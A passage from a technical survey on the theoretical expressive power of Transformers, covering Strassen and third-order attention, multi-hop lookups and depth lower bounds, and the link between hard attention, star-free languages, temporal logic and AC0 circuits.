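$$s_{ijl} = q_i \cdot (k_j \odot k'_l),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and $k'$ is a second set of keys. Softmax then runs over all pairs, and each pair's value is also a product of two vectors.

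One such head with five dimensions solves Match3. The cosine of $2\pi(x_i + x_j + x_l)/M$ expands into four products, each of three sines or cosines. Each product takes one coordinate, and the fifth coordinate is for the blank token. The rest works as in Match2.

But for 1,000 tokens, a third-order head computes a billion scores, while an ordinary head computes a million. Sanford and colleagues present third-order attention as a theoretical tool, although they suggest that a more efficient form might become practical.

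Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose such a form. Their Strassen attention builds the score from three ordinary dot products:

$$s_{ijl} = \frac{f_i \cdot g_j + g_j \cdot h_l + h_l \cdot f_i}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are three linear maps of the tokens' vectors. The exponential of a sum is a product, so $e^{s_{ijl}}$ splits into a factor for $(i,j)$, one for $(j,l)$ and one for $(l,i)$. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are the $n \times n$ matrices of these factors, the denominator of softmax at position $i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $XYZ$. The numerator has the same form, with the values multiplied into the entries of $Y$.

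The head therefore doesn't need to list all $n^3$ scores. It uses memory proportional to $n^2$ and takes as much time as multiplying a few $n \times n$ matrices for each dimension. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication is about 2.372, compared with 3 for the schoolbook method, but the algorithms that achieve it are far too slow at realistic sizes. The practical gain comes from ordinary matrix products, which graphics processors compute efficiently.

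Although it only adds up pairwise terms, this score can express Match3. To look for triples with the sum $\Sigma$, the head uses

$$-(x_i + x_j + x_l - \Sigma)^2,$$

which is largest when the sum is right. Multiplying out the square gives only terms with one or two of the numbers, and these fit into the three dot products. If all numbers lie between 1 and $M-1$, three of them can only add up to $M$ or $2M$, so two heads are enough.

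For function composition, one head can carry out both lookups at the same time. Suppose the first $n$ tokens list $g$ and the next $n$ list $f$, and write $\phi(j)$ for the number at position $j$. At the query position $i$, the score is proportional to

$$-(\phi(i) - j)^2 - (\phi(j) - (l - n))^2.$$

The first term is zero when $j$ is the queried position, and the second is zero when $l$ is the position of $f$ given by $g$'s value. The best pair therefore contains the positions for both lookups, and the head copies the number at $l$. This applies quadratic maximisation twice within one softmax. It also needs large numbers, as that method does, because the constructions multiply their scores by powers of $n$.

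Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained one-layer models on simplified versions of these tasks, with inputs of about 25 to 64 tokens. They ran each set-up eight times and compared median accuracies. Only Strassen and third-order attention reached high accuracy on all the tasks, and ordinary attention did clearly worse. Strassen attention trained faster and more steadily than third-order attention. Triangular attention, an older mechanism whose tokens represent pairs of items, trained fastest on the composition of relations because it has the structure of that task built in. It could not run on Match3 or function composition unless the input was rearranged.

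These experiments compare single layers on short inputs. An ordinary Transformer can solve function composition with a second layer, which takes far less computation than scoring every pair of positions. Strassen attention has a clearer potential advantage on tasks such as Match3 and composing relations, for which nobody has found an efficient solution with a few ordinary layers.

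## How many layers a chain of lookups needs

A second layer lets a Transformer use the result of one lookup as the query for another. A k-hop lookup is a chain of $k$ lookups in which each result becomes the next query. Often the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of $k$, rather than by one for every hop.

### Doubling the reach of a pointer

Suppose each of eight positions stores a pointer, the number of another position. Starting from position 1, four hops along the pointers lead to 5, then 2, then 7, then 3.

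| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop (given) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two hops (after one layer) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Four hops (after two layers) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The direct method follows one pointer per layer. In layer 1, position 1 uses its pointer, 5, as the query, attends to position 5 and copies the pointer stored there, which is 2. In layer 2 it uses 2 as the query and copies 7, and in layer 3 it uses 7 and copies 3. Position 1 already holds the first pointer at the start, so $k$ hops take $k-1$ layers.

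Doubling is faster because every position does a lookup at the same time and stores the result. After layer 1, each position holds the number two hops lead to, as in the second row of pointers. In layer 2, position 1 attends to position 2 and copies its two-hop result, 3. Two hops followed by two hops make four, so position 1 has its answer after two layers. Each further layer doubles the number of hops covered, so a thousand hops take 10 layers instead of 999.

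If $k$ is not a power of two, the head copies two numbers instead of one. To follow seven hops, layer 1 computes the two-hop results. In layer 2, each position attends to the position two hops away and copies both its one-hop and its two-hop result, which gives three hops and four hops. In layer 3, each position attends to the position four hops away and copies the three-hop result stored there.

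Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, applied doubling to a chain of induction steps, each starting from the position that the previous one reached. In "b a e b c a b e b d e a", one hop from the last a leads to the b after the previous a. A second hop leads from that b to c, which followed the b before it. They proved that a causally masked Transformer with one head per layer and a constant width can do $k$ hops in

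$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. For $k = 1$ this gives the two layers of an ordinary induction head, and each doubling of $k$ adds one layer. The small Transformers they trained on the task followed the same pattern.

Models that read a sequence from left to right into a fixed-size memory can't do this because they can't look up an arbitrary earlier position. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network of this kind needs either $k$ layers or a memory that grows at least as fast as $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the sequence length. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for state-space models, a newer family of recurrent models.

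### Attention as message passing

To find out which other problems a few layers can solve, Sanford and colleagues compared Transformers with massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of data-processing systems such as MapReduce. The input consists of $N$ words of about $\log N$ bits each, spread over many machines. Each machine has room for only $s$ words, where $s$ grows like $N^\delta$ for some $\delta$ below 1, so no machine can hold the whole input. In every round, each machine computes any function of what it has in memory, then sends and receives at most $s$ words. An algorithm's complexity is just the number of rounds it takes.

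An algorithm with $R$ rounds becomes a Transformer with $R+1$ layers. Each position simulates one machine, and attention delivers the messages. A receiver has no advance information about which machines will write to it, so its query is a code for its own number. Each sender's key combines the codes of all the machines it is writing to. The dot product is then high for exactly the senders with a message for the receiver, and the head averages their values.

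This average blends the messages of up to $s$ senders, including messages meant for other machines. To keep them readable, each sender writes several copies of every message, labelled with its address, into different parts of a long vector. Some copies overlap in the average, but enough stay intact for the receiver to recover the messages meant for it.

This redundancy requires a width of order $s^4 \log N$, with numbers of about $\log N$ bits. For a million words and machines with room for 10 words each, the width is about 200,000, ignoring constant factors. If each machine has room for 32 words, the width exceeds a million. At that width a single position could collect the entire input, so we could no longer learn anything about depth from the simulation. The theorem is therefore useful only when $s$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/4}$. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes a later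 version that allows larger memories by using a constant number of layers for each round instead of one.

Machines can also simulate Transformers. One machine per token computes that token's query, key and value, and one machine per pair of tokens computes the pair's score. Other machines distribute the vectors and add up the weighted values. Simulating an $L$-layer Transformer takes a number of rounds proportional to $L$, provided the number of heads times the width grows more slowly than $N$. The simulation needs about $N^2$ machines because attention compares all pairs of tokens.

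In both directions, local computation is unlimited, so the feed-forward network at a position may compute any function of its vector. This makes lower bounds stronger, because if machines with unlimited local computation need many rounds, a Transformer with ordinary feed-forward networks needs many layers too.

For upper bounds, however, ignoring the computation inside each machine can make a problem look easier than it is. One example is composing a long list of rearrangements of five objects, which probably lies outside TC0. Each machine can compose as many rearrangements as fit into its memory and pass on the result. With ten per machine, six rounds reduce a million rearrangements to one. If the memory grows like $N^\delta$, the number of rounds stays constant.

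In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out that a constant number of rounds of massively parallel computation is enough for every problem in NC1, so more tasks count as easy under this model than under any other theory they compared. When they tested seven theories on trained models, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy.

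### A lower bound that rests on a conjecture

Sanford and colleagues used the simulation by machines to argue that doubling is close to optimal. Their argument relies on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which states that machines with a memory of $N^\delta$ words need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell whether a graph is one cycle through all $N$ points or two separate cycles of $N/2$ points each.

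The pointers in the table above form one cycle of eight positions, so four hops take each position to a different one. If they formed two cycles of four, four hops would take every position back to itself. A network that can follow $N/2$ hops can therefore distinguish the two cases. If a small Transformer could do this with far fewer than $\log N$ layers, the machines that simulate it would refute the conjecture.

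Assuming the conjecture, Sanford and colleagues proved that $k$ induction hops need a number of layers proportional to $\log k$. The result covers values of $k$ that grow as a power of $N$, up to about $\sqrt N$, and Transformers whose number of heads times width grows more slowly than $k^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. Doubling is then optimal up to a constant factor, though fewer than $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers might be enough.

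The conjecture remains unproved, although *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) calls it "widely believed". *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) recounts that machines can evaluate a circuit of depth $d$ in about $d/\log n$ rounds, which is a constant number for circuits in NC1. Proving that the cycle problem needs more than a constant number of rounds would therefore show that it lies outside NC1, which is an open question.

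### A lower bound without conjectures

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for several layers that doesn't depend on any conjecture. It applies to decoders, which are Transformers with causal masking, and to a chain of lookups that prevents doubling. The prompt lists $L$ tables in the order $z_L, \dots, z_1$, followed by a starting value $z_0$ and a query $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$. The answer is $i_L$, where

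$$i_1 = z_1(z_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell).$$

The tables are like railway timetables in which the next station depends on the current station and the day of travel, but the prompt gives the days only at the end. Causal masking prevents a timetable entry from attending to those days, so the station two hops ahead can't be computed at that entry. The last position therefore has to follow the chain one hop at a time.

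With $L+1$ layers, this takes only a constant number of heads, and the dimension can grow as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. With $L$ layers, the task is impossible if the number of heads $H$, the dimension $d$ and the bits of precision $p$ satisfy

$$Hdp \;\le\; n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

The number of layers $L$ may be any constant, or even grow slowly, roughly like $\log\log n$.

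Without masking, every table entry can read the query in the first layer, and doubling reduces the depth to order $\log L$. Putting the query before the tables should do the same for a decoder. So the number of layers a chain needs depends on both the number of hops and the order of the prompt.

**The proof** divides the prompt among $L+2$ people, one for each table, one for the starting value and one for the query. In each layer, people later in the prompt may tell earlier ones everything they know. The earlier people answer with partial sums of attention, which take at most $2Hdp$ bits for each token the later person holds. The earlier people then forget what they were told, because under causal masking a later token cannot change the vector at an earlier position. The first tables in the prompt are far longer than the later ones, so the answers can describe only a small part of them.

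Chen and colleagues show by induction that after each layer, many versions of the long tables still lead to the same answers. Suppose this holds after $\ell$ layers. The people after table $z_\ell$ then can't distinguish its remaining versions, so the next answers they receive from the longer tables are the same for every version. The proof can therefore fix those answers once rather than once per version, which leaves many versions of the longer tables.

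After $L$ layers, the last person has received the same messages for a large set of versions of $z_L$, so they must give the same final answer for all of them. But the final answer is an entry of $z_L$, and different queries and intermediate results select many different entries. All the remaining versions would have to agree on all of those entries, but there are too many versions for that to be possible.

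The depth bound is tight, since $L$ layers fail where $L+1$ succeed, but the size bound is very weak. With 32 heads, 128 dimensions and 16 bits, as in the earlier examples, the two-layer theorem applies only to prompts of at least $2^{4096}$ tokens.

A Transformer can also save a layer by brute force, with the last position collecting the entire shortest table in layer 1. For two layers and the table sizes used in the proof, this takes a width of about $n^{0.71}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem rules out only sizes up to $n^{0.004}$, so the threshold could lie anywhere between these values.

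Work from 2026 extends this bound but doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap:

- *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adds layers of linear attention, a cheaper mechanism that compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. Even $2^{3L^2}$ such layers for each of the $L$ ordinary ones, or 4,096 when $L = 2$, can't replace the missing layer.
- Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, reuse the bound for a more general task, with slightly weaker numbers. They think that a width bound proportional to $n$ may be within reach without a breakthrough in complexity theory.
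- Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, list it as an open problem to prove any such bound for several softmax layers with unlimited precision, even with masking. They prove one for recurrent networks and masked linear attention, which can't find the $i$-th bit of a list in any constant number of small layers if $i$ comes last. Softmax attention does this in one layer.

The proof by Chen and colleagues depends on masking. For unmasked Transformers of constant depth, they show that proving even size $n^\varepsilon$ is too small would imply a breakthrough on circuits with threshold gates, which generalise majority gates.

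### What logarithmic depth adds

Doubling also works for other operations that can be grouped in any way. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* to show that Transformers can solve two important problems if their depth grows with $\log n$.

The first is recognising regular languages, the languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading a string once. We can treat each token as a small table that maps the machine's old states to new ones. Repeatedly composing neighbouring tables in pairs reduces $n$ tables to one in about $\log_2 n$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's Transformer does this in $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers. Another version repeats one block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, so the same weights work for every length.

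Their other problem is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one given point of a graph to another. For every pair of points, the network stores whether a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps connects them. A path of up to twice that length exists if there is a suitable midpoint $k$:

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \;=\; \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

For $n$ points, this takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers. The network also needs one position for every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$, so the input must include $n^3$ blank padding tokens.

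Both constructions use average-hard attention and about $\log n$ bits of precision. The low-precision softmax constructions of Brösamle and Eckstein also recognise regular languages in logarithmic depth.

Unless TC0 equals NC1, no Transformer of fixed depth can solve either problem at every length. More width wouldn't help, since Merrill and Sabharwal show that fixed-depth Transformers stay within TC0 even if their width grows as a power of $n$. According to Svete and colleagues, extra width only provides more space for intermediate results. Even logarithmic depth isn't enough for the hardest polynomial-time problems, such as evaluating a circuit described in the input, unless all polynomial-time problems can be solved quickly in parallel.

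### Fixed depth and bounded contexts

Real models have a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length, so it is fair to ask whether growth with $\log n$ matters in practice. The formulas also give an input size that a fixed number of layers is sure to handle, if the weights are right:

| Task | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Induction hops | about 2.1 billion | about $6 \times 10^{23}$ |
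| Regular languages | 64 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Graph connectivity | 128 points | about 2.1 billion points |

For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal give the larger figures of 107 and 440,000 tokens because they ignore the rounding in their formula. A graph with 128 points already requires about 2.1 million padding tokens, so the figures for graphs are less favorable than they look.

So the objection is right about chains of induction hops. A 32-layer model has enough depth for any such chain that fits into its context. If the query comes last, as in the task of Chen and colleagues, the known construction handles only 31 hops with 32 layers. But their theorem doesn't prove that 32 layers are too few for longer chains in prompts of realistic length.

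Depth matters much more for regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal trained Transformers with 6 to 24 layers to compose rearrangements of five objects, using sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. For each depth, they took the best training run and measured how far into the sequence the model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. Each doubling of this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their formula. At 24 layers, the fitted line gives a length of about 310 tokens. Extra width helped far less, with each doubling adding about 7 tokens in six-layer models.

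Large language models often fail at chains of lookups that need far fewer layers than they have. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a birth year when they first had to identify an intermediate person without writing that person's name. After training on a trillion tokens, only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 per cent accuracy, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Such models have many more layers than two lookups require, so the difficulty must lie in what they learn.

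*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found no sign that language models use their later layers to combine intermediate results. But those studies averaged their measurements over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide a few tokens where the later layers matter.

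## What selection alone can compute

Most of the constructions so far combine selection with other resources, such as averages over tied positions, large position numbers or extra layers for longer inputs. Unique-hard attention isolates selection, because every head copies the vector of exactly one position. When the number of layers is fixed, theorists can often determine exactly which languages such a network recognises.

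### Few tokens, chosen from all of them

Before the first layer, each position's vector depends on one token. In every layer, a position combines its own vector with one vector per head. With $H$ heads, the number of tokens behind a vector therefore grows at most by a factor of $H+1$ per layer, and after $L$ layers it is at most

$$(H+1)^L.$$

With three layers of one head each, the final answer draws on the contents of at most eight tokens, even if the input has a million. For 32 layers of 32 heads, the bound is about $4 \times 10^{48}$, which is no restriction in practice. The bound still matters in proofs because it doesn't grow with the input length.

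The choice of these tokens can still depend on the whole input. To check that a string contains only 1s, a head at the last position can score every 0 higher than every 1, so that it attends to a 0 if there is one. The answer is then computed from only the last token and the one the head attends to, but changing any 1 in "1111" to a 0 changes the answer.

*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) uses palindromes (strings that read the same backwards) as a larger example. In layer 1, each position attends to its mirror image and marks itself if the two tokens differ. In layer 2, an end marker attends to the leftmost marked position. For "abcca", positions 2 and 4 are marked because b and c differ, so the end marker attends to position 2 and the network rejects the string. The decision uses only three tokens, but a mismatch anywhere in the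 string would also have caused a rejection.

### Star-free languages

The palindrome network needs position encodings. Without them, a Transformer with unique-hard attention can produce only finitely many different vectors, whatever the length of the input. If a layer has one head and receives $N$ different vectors, each output depends on a position's own vector and the vector it selects, if any, so there are at most $N(N+1)$ different outputs. With a three-letter alphabet, there are at most 12 vectors after one layer, 156 after two and 24,492 after three.

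The languages such a network can recognise are the star-free languages, a proper subset of the regular languages. We can build them from single symbols and the empty string using union, concatenation and complement (taking all strings that are not in a language), without the Kleene star, which repeats a pattern any number of times.

Some languages that we usually write with a star are still star-free. The language $(ab)^*$ contains the empty string, "ab", "abab" and so on. A string over a and b belongs to it unless the string starts with b, ends with a, or contains "aa" or "bb". We can express each of these four conditions without a star, and $(ab)^*$ is the complement of their union. The language $(aa)^*$, which contains the strings made up of an even number of a's and no other letters, is not star-free.

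In the smallest finite-state machine for a star-free language, reading any string $w$ enough times in a row leads to a state that another $w$ does not change. The smallest machine for $(aa)^*$ instead switches between two states with each a. Roughly, membership in a star-free language can depend on whether something happens, but not on whether it happens an even number of times.

### Linear temporal logic

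Linear temporal logic describes the same languages with formulas that are true or false at each position of a string. The simplest formulas are true wherever a particular token appears, and larger ones combine smaller ones with "and", "or", "not" and "since". The formula "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true at position $i$ if $\psi$ is true at some earlier position $j$ and $\varphi$ is true at every position between $j$ and $i$. A string belongs to a formula's language if the formula is true at the string's last position.

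For example, "the token is #, and (the token is b) since (the token is #)" describes all strings that end in a #, zero or more b's and another #. "True since $\psi$" means that $\psi$ held at some earlier position. "False since $\psi$" means that $\psi$ held at the previous position, because any position in between would have to satisfy "false", which is impossible.

Results by Kamp (1968) and by McNaughton and Papert (1971) together show that these formulas define exactly the star-free languages. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved that Transformers with unique-hard attention, strict causal masking, rightmost tie-breaking and no position encodings recognise exactly this class.

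### From a formula to a head

The flip-flop task shows how one head can evaluate "since". A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit. In a simple version, the tokens are "write 0", "write 1", "read 0", "read 1" and "skip". A string belongs to the flip-flop language if the value in every read token matches the most recently written value.

The stored value is 1 if "the token is not write 0" since "the token is write 1". In layer 1, a head gives all write tokens a score of 1 and all other tokens a score of 0. Since ties go to the right, it attends to the latest write and copies its value:

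| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | write 1 | skip | write 0 | skip | read 0 | write 1 | read 0 |
| Attends to | none | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stored value | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Error | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The feed-forward network compares each read token with the stored value and marks an error at position 7. In layer 2, the last position attends to any earlier errors. The Transformer accepts the string only if there are none and the last token is not an error itself.

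The same design works for any formula "$\varphi$ since $\psi$". By the time the network reaches this formula, earlier layers have computed whether $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are true at each position. The new head gives a score of 1 to positions where $\varphi$ is false or $\psi$ is true, and 0 to the others. It copies the truth value of $\psi$ from the rightmost position with the highest score. There are three cases:

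- If $\psi$ is true at that position, $\varphi$ has held at every position since, so the formula is true.
- If $\psi$ is false there, $\varphi$ is false too. Any position where $\psi$ held lies further back, so the failure of $\varphi$ comes in between and the formula is false.
- If no position scores 1, all positions tie and the head selects the previous one. Since $\psi$ is false there, the head again returns the right answer.

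The feed-forward networks handle "and", "or" and "not", so a Transformer can evaluate any formula from the inside out.

The head in this construction uses the same query at every position. *Transformers with unique-hard attention*, a chapter of lecture notes from 2024, concludes that every Transformer of this kind is equivalent to one in which every head does this. For example, to find the most recent earlier copy of the current token, we can use one head for each token in the vocabulary and let the feed-forward network keep the result from the current token's head. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes 50,000 heads instead of one. In this setting, matching queries with keys makes the network smaller but doesn't let it recognise more languages.

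### From a head to a formula

The other direction of the theorem relies on there being finitely many query and key vectors. There are then finitely many scores, so a formula can list every case.

Suppose that for each vector $v$ we already have a formula $B_v$ that is true at exactly the positions holding $v$. Take one possible query. For each score $s$, let $A_s$ be true at positions whose key gives the score $s$ with this query, and $A_{>s}$ at positions with a higher score. Both are just lists of vectors joined by "or". The head then selects a position with score $s$ and vector $v$ exactly when

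$$\text{not }(\text{true since } A_{>s}) \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{not } A_s) \text{ since } (A_s \text{ and } B_v).$$

The left part rules out any higher score, and the right part requires the latest position with score $s$ to hold $v$. Joining these formulas over all queries and scores describes the head completely. The feed-forward network maps finitely many inputs to finitely many outputs, so it only adds another list of cases. Repeating this layer by layer gives one formula for the whole Transformer.

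The formula can be very long. The conversion in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) takes exponential time, and it also covers heads without masking.

Each layer adds one level of nested "since", and a layer with several heads can evaluate all the "since" formulas of one level at once. The number of layers equals the nesting depth of the formula, so Yang and colleagues could apply a known result about depth in temporal logic. Let STAIR$_k$ be the language of strings over a, b and c that contain $k$ a's in a row once we delete all c's. For example, "abaca" is in STAIR$_2$ but not in STAIR$_3$. A Transformer needs at least $k$ layers to recognise STAIR$_k$, however many heads it has, and $k$ layers are enough.

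The doubling trick for chains of lookups does not help here because it stores pointers to distant positions. A network with finitely many vectors can't have a distinct pointer for each position of an arbitrarily long input.

Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, proved that state-space models with diagonal gates and fixed precision can also recognise every star-free language, without selecting anything. These models update the truth value of each "since" formula at every token. Like pure selection without position encodings, they cannot recognise $(aa)^*$.

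### How masking and position encodings change the class

Ordinary causal masking lets a position attend to itself, which strict masking prevents. Yang and colleagues proved that with ordinary masking alone, the Transformer recognises only those star-free languages in which repeating a token next to itself never affects whether a string is in the language. It cannot recognise $(ab)^*$ because it cannot distinguish "ab", which is in the language, from "aab", which is not. It can still recognise the flip-flop language, since writing or reading the same value twice in a row changes nothing.

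Position encodings enlarge the class. If the encodings repeat after a fixed number of positions, as sines and cosines with rational frequencies do, the Transformer recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0. This adds $(aa)^*$, because the encoding of the last position shows whether the length is even. The Transformer still cannot recognise parity, because parity depends on the number of 1s and not on the length. The original Transformer's frequencies were not rational, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

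More generally, Yang and colleagues allow any position encoding that takes finitely many values, even if it depends on the input length. Such an encoding adds formulas about the position itself to the matching logic. For example, if the encoding marks the middle of the string, a Transformer can recognise the strings of the form $\#a^m\#b^m\#$, which do not form a regular language.

Without masking, a Transformer whose position encodings take only finitely many values cannot recognise even $a^*b^*$ (all a's before all b's). In a long enough input, two positions must share the same encoding, and unmasked heads cannot distinguish their order, so swapping an a and a b between them leaves the output unchanged. Encodings with infinitely many values remove this problem. Strobl and colleagues report that Barceló and colleagues proved in 2024 that unmasked Transformers with arbitrary encodings recognise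 every language definable in temporal logic with arbitrary facts about single positions.

### Leftmost and rightmost ties

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unique Hard Attention* that tie-breaking changes what a Transformer with strict causal masking and no position encodings can compute.

Rightmost heads can simulate a leftmost head in two steps. The first head marks every position that has a match before it. Only the first match is left unmarked, so a second head can find it by searching for an unmarked match. The reverse simulation is impossible. Leftmost heads can't even read the previous token, since position $i-1$ would have to score higher than all earlier positions for every $i$.

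Leftmost heads also fail on the flip-flop language, because their selections can change only a limited number of times, whatever the length of the string. For a given query, a newly visible position is selected only if its score is strictly higher than the best so far, and there are finitely many scores. This limits the number of changes for every query, head and layer, and therefore the total.

Take a string that alternates between "write 0" and "write 1" more times than this limit. One of these writes changes no selection. A "read 0" placed just before this write leads to the same output as one placed just after it, although only one of the two reads is correct. Rightmost heads avoid this problem because a later match replaces an earlier one even when the scores are equal.

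Jerad and colleagues proved that leftmost heads correspond to temporal logic with only the operator "at some earlier position". Li and Cotterell had shown in 2025 that softmax Transformers of fixed precision correspond to the same logic, so Jerad and colleagues conclude that leftmost selection is the better model of softmax. They suggest this could explain why trained Transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, and why position encodings that favour recent tokens help in practice.

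However, this equivalence depends on how the computer rounds. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) studies softmax with ordinary floating-point addition from left to right. A token's contribution can then vanish from the denominator of the softmax and still change the numerator, which allows changes that leftmost selection does not. Such Transformers can recognize only star-free languages, and they can recognize all of them if the layers can be connected freely. Only Transformers with a modified, "sharp" form of softmax remain in the weaker class.

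Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, strengthened the weaker class by letting some heads see only the previous token, which adds the operator "at the previous position". The Transformer can then recognise $(ab)^*$, but not the language of correctly matched brackets nested up to two deep, although that language is star-free. In their experiments on English text, mixing ordinary heads with these one-token heads gave the lowest perplexity with every position encoding they tried.

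The results for unique-hard attention are as follows. The number of layers is fixed but arbitrary unless the table gives it.

| Masking and ties | Position encodings | Languages recognised | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causal, rightmost | none | exactly the star-free languages | flip-flop, but not $(aa)^*$ |
| Strict causal, rightmost, $k$ layers | none | formulas with "since" nested up to $k$ deep | STAIR$_k$, but not STAIR$_{k+1}$ |
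| Ordinary causal, rightmost | none | star-free languages that ignore repeated tokens | $(a^+b^+)^*$, but not $(ab)^*$ |
| Strict causal, leftmost | none | formulas with only "at some earlier position" | "the first token is a", but not flip-flop |
| Strict causal, rightmost | periodic | exactly the regular languages in AC0 | $(aa)^*$, but not parity |
| Strict causal, rightmost | finitely many values | temporal logic with facts about single positions | $\#a^m\#b^m\#$, but not parity |
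| None, leftmost | arbitrary | only languages in AC0 | palindromes, but not parity or majority |

In the examples, $a^+$ means one or more a's.

### Hahn's restriction argument

Parity is not star-free, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues rules it out for networks without position encodings. An earlier argument by Hahn works for any position encodings. If we fix a small share of the input bits in the right way, every head attends to those bits, and the network's output depends on almost none of the others.

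In the simplest case, a head gives every 1 a score of 5 and every 0 a score of 1, and it breaks ties by choosing the leftmost position. If we set the first bit to 1, the head attends to it from every position, so no other bit can affect what it retrieves.

In general, scores also depend on positions, so different positions may need different traps. For each head at position $i$ and each possible vector there, Hahn ranks the other positions by the highest score they could reach and keeps the top $k$ as candidates. If we fix one candidate so that it reaches its highest score, no position ranked below it can win, so the head can choose only among a few positions.

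Setting a separate trap for every head could use up the whole input. Hahn therefore starts by fixing the bits that appear on many lists, because each of them serves many heads. He then fixes a small random share of the remaining bits. The probability that this leaves a given head without a trap falls exponentially with $k$, and each head shares candidates with only a limited number of others. The Lovász local lemma then guarantees that some choice of bits gives every head a trap.

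Each vector after layer 1 then depends on a limited number of free bits. We can treat these vectors as a new input layer and repeat the argument until no attention layers remain. If the vectors depended on at most $c$ bits before a step, they depend on at most

$$c\,(2^c k H + 1)$$

bits after it. Even with one head and $k = 10$, this bound rises from 1 to 21 and then to about 440 million, so the proof says little about inputs of ordinary length. But the bound never depends on $n$. For a long enough input we can leave, say, 90 per cent of the bits free while the output depends on only a constant number of them.

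For parity, flipping any other free bit changes the right answer but not the output. For majority, switching all the other free bits from 0 to 1 reverses the majority but again leaves the output the same. The argument does not apply to the language of strings with only 1s, because fixing a single bit to 0 determines the answer.

### The circuit argument

Hao and colleagues proved more generally that every language that Transformers with unique-hard attention recognise is in AC0. Parity and majority are not in AC0, so these Transformers cannot recognise them.

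The proof replaces each vector with a record of how the network computed it. At the start, this record contains the token, its position and the input length. After each layer, it contains the position's old record and the record selected by each head. For an input of length $n$, a record after $k$ layers needs at most

$$(H+1)^k\,\bigl(2\lceil \log_2(n+1)\rceil + s\bigr)$$

bits, where $s$ is the number of bits per token. With one head, two layers, three letters plus an end marker and 1,000 positions, that is 92 bits. The scores may be any real numbers, since only their order matters, so the proof replaces them with their ranks.

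A circuit can then carry out each layer in a constant number of steps:

1. It computes the score of every pair of positions in parallel. A score depends on a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, so a table of all cases has only polynomially many rows. A circuit of depth 3 can store it.
2. It compares all pairs of scores. A position has the highest score if an AND gate confirms that it wins or ties every comparison.
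3. It keeps a position only if no earlier one also has the highest score, which breaks ties to the left.
4. It combines each record with its position's selection bit through AND gates and merges the results with OR gates, which copies the selected record.

The number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has constant depth and polynomial size.

The result also rules out recognising correctly matched brackets of unlimited depth. If an AC0 circuit could do this, we could use it to test whether any string of $n$ brackets has equally many opening and closing ones, which AC0 circuits cannot do. We would put $n$ opening brackets before the string and $n$ closing brackets after it. The added opening brackets ensure that every closing bracket in the original string has a partner, so the whole string matches exactly when the original has equally many of each kind. With a fixed limit on the nesting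 depth, the language is star-free and selection is enough to recognise it.

The proof by Hao and colleagues has three premises:

- The number of layers and heads does not grow with the input.
- Each initial vector depends only on its own token, its position and the input length.
- Each head returns the vector of a single position.

The result holds for any position encodings, any precision and any function at each position. An ordinary softmax Transformer satisfies the argument's first two premises but not the third, because the output of a head that averages can depend on any subset of the positions. Hao and colleagues point out that there are then exponentially more possible vectors, so the limit on the number of bits no longer holds.

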